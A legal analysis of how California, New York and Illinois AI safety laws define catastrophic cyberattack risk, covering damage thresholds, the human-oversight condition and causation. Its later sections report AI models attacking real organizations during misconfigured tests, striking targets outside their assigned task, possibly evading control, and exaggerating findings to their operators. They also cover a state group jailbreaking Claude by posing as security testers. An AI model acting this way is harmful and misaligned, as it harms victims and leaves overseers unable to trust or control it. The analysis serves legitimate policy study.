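EMOI, an Ohio company that sells scheduling and billing software to medical offices, suffered a ransomware attack in September 2019. It paid three bitcoins, then worth $35,000, and recovered most of its files, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. EMOI claimed on its property policy. An appeals court sided with EMOI, but the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously reversed in December 2022 because software "does not have a physical existence" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The policy's definition of covered "media" included computer software, as Levine and Huckaba (2023) noted in a critical commentary, but the policy still required physical damage.

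A California appeals court had ruled the same way in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), in which a database crashed during an update. It held that the loss of the data, without damage to anything tangible, was not a direct physical loss. A federal court in Maryland reached the opposite conclusion in *National Ink & Stitch v. State Auto* (2020), where the policy listed software and data as covered property. Ransomware had left the policyholder with missing files and a slower system, and the court held that this was physical loss or damage.

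*EMOI* would give a developer only weak support for arguing that locked files are not damaged property, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the damage or loss to be physical, and both expressly include intangible property. The Ohio court called software "entirely intangible", as quoted in Kennedys' *Getting physical*. That description defeated EMOI's claim, but it would bring software within the definition in the state AI laws.

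Insurance practice favours the developer's position that lost income is not property damage. A standard commercial property policy covers buildings and equipment in one part and "business income" in another, and the income cover pays only if covered damage to property caused the shutdown. Insurers and their customers thus treat lost income as a consequence of property damage that needs its own clause and often its own limit. A judge who looked to insurance for the ordinary meaning of "damage to property" would find little reason to include lost income.

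### How computer crime law treats lost revenue

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, defines "damage" and "loss", which the state AI laws leave undefined. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of responding to the attack and restoring data, and any lost revenue or other consequential damages "incurred because of interruption of service". Victims can sue under the statute as well as report the crime, and companies have used it to recover money for stolen and destroyed data, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2007) explained.

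The federal definition of damage supports counting locked or corrupted systems, since ransomware impairs availability. The federal definition of loss could support either side on lost income. SB 53 covers "loss" as well as "damage", and a lawyer could argue that, in the context of hacking, loss includes revenue lost through interruption. But the federal statute measures loss to a victim, while SB 53 measures loss of property, and importing the whole federal definition would make the words "of property" redundant. Congress also named lost revenue explicitly, which suggests that a legislature would name it if it meant to count it.

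California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, defines "injury" to include the deletion of data and the denial of access to legitimate users. The definition does not mention revenue, but it further supports treating a locked system as harmed. A Californian court would probably look at it before the federal statute.

Lost income is even harder to count as property damage when the attack never reached the company's own systems. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a large gas leak sued over the customers they lost when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence because their losses were purely economic, without injury to anyone or to their property. A parts supplier that loses orders because hackers have stopped a car factory is in a similar position. Even if a court measured the damage to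 the factory's computers by the factory's lost profits, it could not treat the supplier's lost profits the same way, because none of the supplier's property was damaged.

### A $1.4 billion attack on three readings

These materials leave three possible ways to add up the cost of an attack:

- The narrow reading counts only physical things, such as ruined machines.
- The middle reading also counts data, money and other intangible property, including the cost of restoring damaged systems.
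- The broad reading also counts income lost while the systems are down.

Suppose an AI system acting without human supervision attacks a manufacturer. The attack ruins $100 million of hardware, and restoring data and systems costs $150 million. The company pays a ransom of $50 million and loses $1.1 billion of revenue before production resumes.

| Component | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
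| Ruined hardware | $100 million | counts | counts | counts |
| Restoring data and systems | $150 million | no | counts | counts |
| Ransom | $50 million | no | counts | counts |
| Lost revenue | $1.1 billion | no | no | counts |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1.4 billion |
| Above $1 billion? | | no | no | yes |

This attack meets the threshold only under the broad reading. The narrow reading is hard to defend because it ignores the word "intangible". The middle reading fits the text best. A ransom is a loss of property because money is property, and courts commonly measure damage by the cost of repair. The broad reading is arguable, particularly in California, where courts must construe SB 53 liberally, but it succeeds only if a court accepts lost income as part of the cost of property damage.

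The broad total in the table also overstates the company's loss because it counts lost revenue, and an idle factory spends less on steel and electricity. Insurers therefore usually pay for lost profit plus the expenses that continue during the shutdown, such as wages and rent. If the manufacturer saved $400 million by not producing, its lost income was $700 million and the total is exactly $1 billion, which does not exceed the threshold. Any sales that customers only postponed would reduce the total further.

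A court might also award a smaller amount for loss of use, based on the cost of renting equivalent systems. If replacement computing capacity would have cost $60 million for the period of the shutdown, the middle total rises to $360 million, which is still little more than a third of the threshold.

The limits of the middle reading are also uncertain. Companies often report a single cost for an attack, which can combine repair, such as paying engineers to rebuild a database, with spending that is not repair, such as lawyers, call centres and credit monitoring for people whose data leaked. A court would probably exclude money spent making the new system more secure than the old one, because that is an improvement.

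### What real attacks cost

No frontier model carried out the four attacks below, so none would be a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They show how the size of the loss depends on how "property damage" is interpreted.

The 2017 malware NotPetya permanently scrambled data on the computers it reached, at an estimated worldwide cost of about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. FedEx estimated its losses at about $400 million, mainly from disruption at its European subsidiary TNT. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, whose policies expressly covered the destruction and corruption of data. The insurers contested the claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that defence in 2023.

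Merck's accounts don't match the legal categories well. For 2017 it reported about $260 million of lost sales and $285 million of other costs, after some insurance payments. Those other costs combined repair work with the expense of running factories below capacity, and only the repair work clearly counts as property damage. Under the middle reading, the attack as a whole would meet the threshold only if destroyed data, ruined equipment and restoration made up more than a tenth of the $10 billion. That is plausible, but no public breakdown shows whether they did, and the total also depends on counting all the victims as one incident.

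Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, shut down its systems after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported a total cost of about $3.1 billion for that year, including about $2.2 billion in direct response costs and roughly $870 million in business disruption. The $22 million ransom was less than 1% of the total.

The larger figure is not all property loss. UnitedHealth's response costs included rebuilding the claims platform, but also extra medical bills it paid because it had suspended some of its usual controls on care. Under the middle reading, the attack meets the threshold only if more than $1 billion went on restoration and similar items. Hospitals and doctors also waited weeks for their money, and UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion to keep them operating. Most of what they were owed was late rather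 than lost, and they kept their right to be paid, so a court would probably count the cost of the delay as the loss, not the full amount of the bills.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) at the end of August 2025 comes closest to the worked example. The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of large cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) across more than 5,000 organizations. JLR bore over half the total, most of which came from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

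JLR reported exceptional costs of £196 million (about $260 million) for the quarter in which the attack happened. Even if all of it went to restoration, the attack would reach only about a quarter of the $1 billion threshold on the middle reading. On the broad reading, JLR's share of the losses alone exceeds $1 billion, so the result would not depend on its suppliers' losses.

In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, by contrast, almost the whole loss was stolen currency, and the exchange kept operating. Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea altered the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers and took about 400,000 units of the currency ether, then worth nearly $1.5 billion. Ether has an exact quantity and its holder controls it exclusively, so it fits the test in *Kremen* at least as well as a domain name does. The theft would exceed the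 threshold even if lost income did not count.

The value of the coins stolen from Bybit fell with the price of ether to about $600 million by early April 2025, but by August it was higher than on the day of the theft. Neither act specifies when to value lost property. California's usual rule for conversion starts from the value at the time of the taking, which would put Bybit's loss above $1 billion regardless of later price changes.

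| Attack | Estimated total | Above $1 billion on the middle reading? | Above $1 billion on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | plausible, if all victims count together | yes, if all victims count together |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | unclear | yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | no | yes |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | yes | yes |

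Under the middle reading, therefore, stealing $1.1 billion of cryptocurrency would meet the threshold, while stopping a country's car production for a month might not, even if the shutdown cost more and put more people out of work. Nothing in the committee's September analysis suggests that lawmakers intended that difference. A developer that follows the middle reading should expect the clearest financial cases to be thefts from exchanges and banks, and attacks that destroy data or equipment on a very large scale. It would also have to consider any long shutdown at a large company if it followed the broad reading.

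### Who could settle the question

The property, insurance and hacking decisions discussed above predate the three AI acts, so none interprets the acts' wording. Courts in New York and Illinois cannot enforce their states' acts until January 2027. In California, a ruling on that wording would most likely come from a penalty case brought by the Attorney General or from an employee's retaliation suit.

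Either kind of case might end without settling whether these losses count as property damage, because SB 53 excuses a wrong statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that left lost income out of its published assessment could cite most of the authorities above, and the Attorney General would struggle to show that the developer's reading was unreasonable.

California's agencies have little power to fill the gap by regulation. In AGORA's text, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules that accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's, but it has no express power to define property, damage or loss. New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the act, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes, so the office could settle whether lost income counts. A developer could still challenge such a rule, because New York courts decide pure questions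 of statutory meaning for themselves. Until a court struck the rule down, however, every developer covered by the act would have the same method for calculating a loss.

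## The condition that the attack lacks meaningful human oversight

The cyberattack clause in the state acts applies only if nobody meaningfully supervised the model, so an attack that costs several times the $1 billion threshold can still fall outside it. The New York State Senate's text and the other two acts require "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" but do not specify how much supervision is meaningful or who has to provide it.

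Summaries of the law tend to shorten the phrase. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reduces it to "without meaningful human intervention", omitting "oversight" and "supervision". The explainer also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as an alternative to the casualty and damage thresholds, which would make every such attack a catastrophic risk. Under the act, the attack must also meet one of those thresholds.

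### What counts as a cyberattack

People use "cyberattack" for anything from defacing a website to sabotaging a power station, and official definitions differ. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both disrupting or disabling computer systems and stealing controlled information. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal scholars of how international law applies to cyber operations, uses the word for operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. An AI agent that only copied a chip designer's secret plans would commit a cyberattack under NIST's definition but probably not under the manual's. A Californian court would more likely use NIST's definition, because the manual's is for armed conflict.

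Accidents are probably not cyberattacks, however expensive they are. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If an AI agent had written and released that update by mistake, the damage might have exceeded $1 billion, but few people would call it an attack. In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature mentions catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a malfunction only if the model's conduct fits one of the listed kinds.

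Deciding whether an attack requires intent is harder when the attacker is a model. For murder, assault, extortion and theft, the acts' test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, but they make no such comparison for a cyberattack. A court could ask only whether the model broke into or disrupted a system without the owner's permission, which would cover a model that treated a real company's network as part of an exercise.

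The enacted laws do not limit which targets count, whereas SB 1047 covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. An attack on a toy manufacturer would probably not have counted under SB 1047, but it can qualify under SB 53 if the damage is large enough.

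### How much human involvement is too much

In ordinary usage, "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" means that all three are absent, just as a house with no heating, water or electricity lacks all three. An attack that involves a meaningful degree of any one of them therefore falls outside the clause. A state attorney general could argue that the absence of one is enough, but people don't normally use a list after "no" that way.

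The word "meaningful" probably applies to every noun in the list, since courts usually read an adjective before parallel nouns that way. If it didn't, any human intervention, even a single keystroke, would exclude the attack.

Oversight, supervision and intervention overlap, but each can have a distinct meaning. Oversight suggests watching the model while being able to react, supervision suggests directing its work, and intervention means stepping in at a particular moment. A criminal who reads the model's reports for six hours, ready to stop it, but never steps in has overseen the attack without intervening in it. On the ordinary reading, that oversight is enough to exclude the attack.

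Rules on automated decisions provide a possible test for "meaningful". In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted regulations for companies that use software to make important decisions about consumers. Under those rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. European data protection regulators also require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". By this test, a hacker who studies the model's findings and then chooses the next target would be exercising meaningful oversight, but one who presses "approve" every few minutes without reading would not.

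The instruction that starts an attack should not count as human oversight. Someone who tells a model to shut down 20 hospitals and then stops monitoring it has caused the attack without overseeing it. If the instruction did count, the cyberattack clause would apply only to a model that attacked unprompted, and the separate clause on models that evade control would already cover many of those cases.

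Supervision may also cover only part of an attack. Suppose a criminal approves a break-in at one hospital, and the model then extends the attack to 40 others without further approval. The acts require an incident "involving" a model that engages in an unsupervised cyberattack, but they do not require the whole operation to be unsupervised. The later break-ins could therefore qualify even though a person approved the first. A defence lawyer would reply that the attack was one course of conduct with a person in charge.

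### Whose oversight counts

The clause does not specify whose oversight counts. The next clause, on evasion, refers to the control of the model's "frontier developer or user", so the drafters could have named either one here. Read literally, the clause excludes an attack if anybody meaningfully oversaw it. That exclusion is too broad, because a hospital's security team that noticed the intrusion and disconnected some servers would also have intervened. A court would have to hold that intervention by the victims, at least, does not count.

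The "human" in "meaningful human oversight" is most naturally read as the user, meaning whoever is running the model, because people normally supervise work they have ordered. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the danger to models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting". That explanation also fits this reading, because users do the prompting.

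There is some support for reading the clause as referring to the developer's oversight instead. The acts regulate developers, and SB 53 elsewhere uses "oversight mechanisms" for the controls that a model might circumvent when a developer uses it internally. On this reading, an attack with a stolen model, or with one that anyone can download, would nearly always qualify, even if the attacker directed every step, because the developer could not see what the model was doing. A developer's automated filters would not count as human oversight.

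A broader argument is that oversight is meaningful only if it is meant to prevent harm, so a criminal's supervision never counts. SB 53's findings, which refer to malicious uses and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", support this reading, as does the instruction to construe the law liberally. But this reading would bring nearly all criminal misuse into the clause, and lawmakers had just removed wording that covered such misuse more plainly.

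The choice of reading changes the result in ordinary cases. The table assumes that the attack meets one of the harm figures.

| Situation | User's oversight counts | Developer's oversight counts | Anyone's oversight counts | Only protective oversight counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal approves each stage and the developer notices nothing | excluded | covered | excluded | covered |
| A criminal starts the attack and leaves, and the developer notices nothing | covered | covered | covered | covered |
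| A criminal starts the attack and leaves, while the developer's staff watch and could stop it | covered | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| A developer's own model attacks a real company during a test that nobody is watching | covered | covered | covered | covered |

The user reading seems the best of the four. It fits the ordinary meaning of supervising an attack, avoids the absurd result with the hospital's security team, and does not restore what lawmakers removed. It also means that the cyberattack clause does not cover the first situation in the table, in which a criminal stays in charge.

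### Help with a weapon and help with a hack

For cyberattacks, the model has to carry out the attack itself. Under the weapons clause, by contrast, a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction meets the conduct element even if a person directs it throughout. The drafters assumed that a human would build the weapon and that the model would advise.

Two hypothetical groups each plan to kill more than 50 people with a model's help. The first group asks the model, over several weeks, how to make and release a nerve agent. The second group has the model write malware that disables hospital equipment, then corrects the model's mistakes and releases the malware by hand. If both attacks succeed, only the nerve agent attack meets the conduct element. The model wrote the malware for the hospital attack, but writing code is not in itself a cyberattack, and people supervised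 the rest.

Some physical attacks could count even if humans closely directed them. If a model helped hackers take over the controls of a chemical plant and release chlorine over a town, a prosecutor might say it had assisted in the release of a chemical weapon. Federal criminal law treats a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. The state acts don't define the term, so a court could adopt the federal definition, and the model's help would then count. The argument would not work for an attack on a bank or a power grid.

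The exclusion for publicly available information does not explain the difference, even though hackers can find a great deal of attack code online, because the exclusion applies to every kind of conduct on the list. If lawmakers had included expert-level assistance with cyberattacks, it would still have excluded a model that only repeated a published technique.

### Theft, extortion and evading control

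The same oversight condition applies to extortion and theft, which matter mainly for conduct that may not be a cyberattack. For example, a model could phone a company's finance staff in their director's cloned voice and persuade them to transfer money without breaking into a computer. That conduct would be theft by false pretense if a human did it, so it qualifies if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion.

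The crimes listed in SB 53 are difficult to apply to a model because most of them depend on a state of mind. Theft, for example, usually requires an intention to keep the property. A court could infer that intention from the conduct, as it does with human thieves, without deciding whether a model can intend anything. The list is also narrower than the equivalent clause in SB 1047, which covered any offence in California's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as aiding such an offence. SB 53's list omits vandalism and arson, so an attack that only destroys property has to qualify as a cyberattack.

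The evasion clause has no oversight condition, so it could cover a model that goes beyond its instructions during a supervised operation. For example, an agent told to enter one company's network might also attack the company's customers. That would plainly be "evading" control if the agent had disabled the stop command, but a mistake if it had misread its instructions and stopped when told to.

Jailbreaking, in which a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, does not easily count as evasion. The developer loses some control, but the act requires the model to do the evading, and here the user got around the safeguards. A broader interpretation would also make the oversight condition nearly pointless, since criminals who use a commercial model usually have to get past its safeguards first.

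### How assistance dropped out of the text

California's earlier drafts covered assistance. SB 1047 applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, regardless of human supervision. Its only oversight condition was in the separate clause on other crimes, and was easier to meet because it required "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" rather than no meaningful oversight.

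The first version of New York's RAISE Act had no separate cyberattack clause. A cyberattack counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and its conduct would be a crime if a human committed it. SB 53's phrase seems to combine New York's "no meaningful" with SB 1047's three nouns, but this is a guess from the wording, because the committee's analyses do not explain its origin. New York's 2026 rewrite adopted the combined version.

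SB 53 began with much wider language. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about oversight. For extortion, theft and other crimes, the bill did set a condition of "limited human intervention".

| Version | Which cyberattacks | Does assistance count? | Condition about human involvement |
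|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | on critical infrastructure | yes, if the model gives precise instructions | none |
| RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | those that would be crimes | no separate rule for cyberattacks | no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 | any | yes | none |
| SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | any | no | no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

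The clearest objection to covering assistance came from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members included OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter dated 21 August, the group called the definition of dangerous capability overly broad, partly because it included a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack. It argued that the definitions gave developers no measurable threshold for assessing a model. Nine days earlier, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) had told Newsom that the definition of catastrophic risk was "vague and overly broad", but it did not mention assistance.

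Lawmakers removed the words within about two weeks of the Business Software Alliance's letter. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which tracks the bill, records amendments on 2 and 5 September, and the committee's analysis of the 5 September text already contains the new clause. The timing suggests that the letter had some influence but does not prove it. The group had objected to "materially contribute" and "evade" in the same passage, and lawmakers kept both.

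Committee staff gave no reason for the change beyond the general aim of answering the bill's opponents. They noted that lawmakers had merged the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, but did not mention that assistance with cyberattacks no longer counted. In their September analysis, they even repeated a passage from July that justified the list on the grounds that a model can write malware code. That example fitted the July bill, but by September the cyberattack clause no longer covered a model that wrote malware for a person to use.

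### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

The best-documented test of the condition is a spying operation that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators got Claude to help partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

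Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. In the sequences Anthropic described, the model worked alone for hours, and an operator then reviewed the results in minutes. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second, so nobody could have checked each one.

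GTG-1002's operation probably had too much human oversight to meet this condition, even though Claude did a large share of the work. The condition depends on how much control people had, and a person can make every important decision while a model does 90% of the work. GTG-1002's operators understood Claude's reports, could stop it, and approved the step that did the damage. They also had a reason to check its work, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work.

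The model ran unsupervised for hours between approvals, and a prosecutor could still argue that those periods were separate conduct. That argument would be more persuasive if the main damage had happened during one of them, but in this case people decided what to steal.

The result changes if a court looks at the developer's oversight. Anthropic had not noticed the operation when it began, so it had no oversight at that stage. After detecting the activity, it investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. An attack in that period might therefore have had meaningful oversight from Anthropic's staff, and the clause could stop applying to the campaign partway through. This is another reason to prefer the user reading.

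Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, GTG-1002 would easily have met the conduct element, because the model at least assisted in cyberattacks. It would not have been a catastrophe under either version of the bill, because Anthropic reported nothing to suggest losses near $1 billion. Anthropic's percentages are its own estimates, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

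### Models that attacked real organizations during tests

In 2026 the question of human oversight arose in incidents that involved no criminal. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, and harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Agents under test at OpenAI had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

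In these cases the developer was also the user, so there is little dispute over whose oversight counts. The remaining question is whether anyone at the company meaningfully oversaw the model at the time. Designing a test and choosing its goal is closer to giving the first instruction than to supervising what follows, and reading the logs weeks later is too late. The gap between the first breaches in April and the disclosure in July suggests, but does not prove, that nobody was watching closely.

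A tester might also watch the whole exercise and be able to stop the model, but not understand what its actions are doing because they believe the targets are simulated. This would not be meaningful oversight under a test like that of California's privacy regulator, which requires someone who can interpret the output. An attack on a real company could then meet the condition even though a tester was watching.

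It is less clear whether the models evaded control. A model that uses a connection its developer left open by mistake has not necessarily done so. The case for evasion is stronger if the developer set limits and the model went beyond them. Anthropic's incidents show that the conduct can happen, but none appears to have come near the casualty or damage thresholds.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models attack targets outside their assigned task. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no real system was at risk, so the figures are not estimates of how often this would happen in normal use. They still make it harder for a developer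 to claim that an unsupervised attack was unforeseeable. A user could supervise a lawful task and still miss an attack that the model added to it.

### Is the condition too narrow?

The condition has a reasonable purpose. An attack that nobody supervised may have no obvious culprit, whereas ordinary law can punish a person who directs a model through an attack. Human attention also limits the size of an operation. If an operator needs an hour to review each target, attacking 3,000 companies takes 3,000 hours, but a model that needs no review can attack as many as its computing power allows. The condition targets that danger, which older hacking tools mostly did not create to the same degree.

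The oversight condition also addresses a fair complaint about the July draft. Almost any model that can program can assist in a cyberattack, if only by fixing an error in a script or translating a fraudulent email. The harm thresholds and the requirement of material contribution would have excluded most trivial help, but developers would still have had to consider every way their models might help a hacker.

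The clause's drawback is that it leaves out attacks directed by a person, the kind of misuse that developers have described most often. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal who was directing the operation had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. If a far larger operation of this kind caused $2 billion of property loss, the attacker's involvement would not reduce the harm to the victims.

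Critics can also argue that nominal supervision would be enough to keep the condition from being met. After a disaster, the developer, unlike the attacker, would have a reason to care about SB 53, and it could cite a few approvals in the logs as proof that a person was in charge. The word "meaningful" partly answers this objection, since an approval given without thought should not count. But the logs record only that the operator typed "continue", not whether they had read anything first.

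This problem is smaller when a developer assesses risk in advance. If a model can complete a billion-dollar attack without help, the developer should expect some users to run it unsupervised, even if people stayed involved in past attacks. The condition matters more for a model that still needs a skilled person at a few points. Such a model could help a criminal group achieve much more than it could alone, but the cyberattack clause would not require the developer to count that danger.

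Lawmakers could have narrowed the July draft without excluding assistance altogether. They could have kept SB 1047's "precise instructions" wording, or extended "expert-level assistance" from weapons to cyberattacks. Either change would have excluded routine programming help but covered a model that guided a criminal through sabotaging a power grid. The EU's Code of Practice is broader. It refers to "enabling" attacks and does not require the model to act alone.

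## How much the model must contribute to the harm

Even if a model breaks into a hospital network unsupervised and causes $2 billion of damage, the state definitions apply only if the developer's activities "materially contribute" to that damage. This contribution is in doubt whenever the attacker had alternatives, since a skilled gang might have broken in without the model or with a competitor's. The acts do not specify how much difference the model has to make.

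### From the developer to the damage

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the causal chain begins when a developer trains, stores, runs or releases a model. The model then commits one of the listed acts, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack, and people die or lose property as a result. The developer does not have to be at fault, so a company that took every reasonable precaution still contributes to an attack if its model carries out most of it.

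The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". A risk is material if it is large enough to matter, and a model's contribution is material if it plays a large enough part in causing the harm. An attack with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening is not a material risk, even if the model would play the decisive part in it. If a model only corrects the spelling in ransom notes, it makes no material contribution, however likely the attack is. None of the acts gives a minimum probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion attack is an expected loss of $50 million a year, which most companies would consider material.

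In tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs, an event can be foreseeable without being likely. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a man in a telephone booth near a busy road. The California Supreme Court let his claim against the companies responsible for the booth go ahead, holding that foreseeability covers anything likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account. By that standard, developers can foresee that criminals will try to hack companies with their models, but whether they can foresee a $1 billion loss depends on the model. An attack that nobody could have foreseen would fall outside the definition, even if it killed thousands of people.

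### Public information and other software

SB 53 excludes publicly available information on causation grounds, because a model that repeats a published technique adds little to what an attacker could already find. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers added this exclusion late in drafting.

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a similar exclusion, but only for information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably access. SB 53 has no such limit, so it arguably excludes material that only a specialist would find, such as working attack code in an obscure conference paper.

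SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about which other sources of the same information can excuse a developer's model. SB 1047 ruled out only the large models it covered and their derivatives as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed to a small AI model that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules out foundation models of any size, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model outputs the same thing.

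An AI agent acts by outputting text, including commands and code, so a developer might argue that the exclusion covers any attack that relies on published code. Suppose an agent uses published attack code for a known flaw to break into 2,000 companies over a weekend. Most of the danger comes from the agent finding the companies, adapting the code to each network and running it without supervision. A court would probably treat those actions as conduct rather than information.

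SB 53's exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software would probably cover a model that translates a gang's ransom notes, but not one that chooses the victims and operates the gang's existing ransomware. SB 1047's version depended on whether the model had contributed to "the other software's ability" to do harm, so a developer could have argued that a model running old ransomware did not make it more capable. That argument fails under SB 53 because the exclusion refers to the harm itself.

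### "Caused or materially enabled"

SB 1047 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, but excluded harm that the developer's own activities had not caused or materially enabled. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges applying this exclusion would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning whether the attacker could have done the same harm without it. The word "enable" fits that test because it suggests making possible something that was not possible before. By July 2025, SB 53 used "materially contribute" instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This change probably lowered the causal bar, because a person can contribute to a result that would have happened anyway.

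New York's first version also used "caused or materially enabled", but with a special rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), such harm counted against the developer only if it met three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
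- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These conditions applied only to harm inflicted by people, and they protected the developer if no reasonable measure would have prevented the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum presented them as a general standard for all harm and reversed the last one, writing that the harm must have been impossible to prevent by reasonable measures.

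The 2026 rewrite dropped the rule, and developers lost the most. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model despite the best available security and used it to cause harm, the old rule would probably have excluded that harm. Under the amended act, the developer's storage of the model may still count as having materially contributed to it. Courts also lost guidance on criminals who misuse a model, and the public lost a test that focused on the safeguards a developer could have used.

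In return, the amended act covers misuse that is foreseeable but not probable, which suits rare disasters better. It is also easier to apply before a release, because a developer can estimate whether its model would play a real part in an attack but cannot easily judge whether a different design would have stopped an unknown criminal.

The change matters less for cyberattacks than for weapons. New York's first version had a separate condition on human involvement, which would often have excluded a cyberattack with an intervening human anyway. The special rule could still have applied to a criminal who started the model and left. It would have applied in nearly every case involving a chemical or biological weapon, because a person normally builds and releases the weapon.

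### Tests that courts could borrow

Tort law usually starts with the but-for test, which requires the claimant to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

California juries decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state's highest court said that a contribution need only be more than negligible or theoretical. This standard is usually no easier to meet than but-for causation, because the same court held in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the substantial factor test normally includes the but-for test. The exception is for separate causes that were each enough to produce the harm, such as two fires that merge and destroy a house either would have burned down.

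The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* because it found the phrase confusing. The *Restatement* uses the but-for test for factual cause and a separate test for whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. If releasing a model without safeguards is careless because criminals could use it for hacking, a criminal hack falls within that risk, so the criminal's involvement does not automatically free the developer from liability. New York courts take a similar view of intervening acts. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, and a worker was severely burned. The contractor that had failed to protect the site was still liable, because a car entering it was a foreseeable result of that failure.

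The British case *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956) is the closest match to the wording of SB 53. A foundry worker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources. Most of the dust came from hammers for which no dust protection existed, so the employer was not at fault for it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction pipes the employer had allowed to clog. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too small for a court to consider.

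Good arguments support giving "materially contribute" this lower meaning in the AI acts. If it required but-for causation, the exclusion for public information would be largely unnecessary, because a model that repeats what anyone can find seldom changes the outcome. Lawmakers also chose not to use the established phrase "substantial factor", which appeared in New York's first version.

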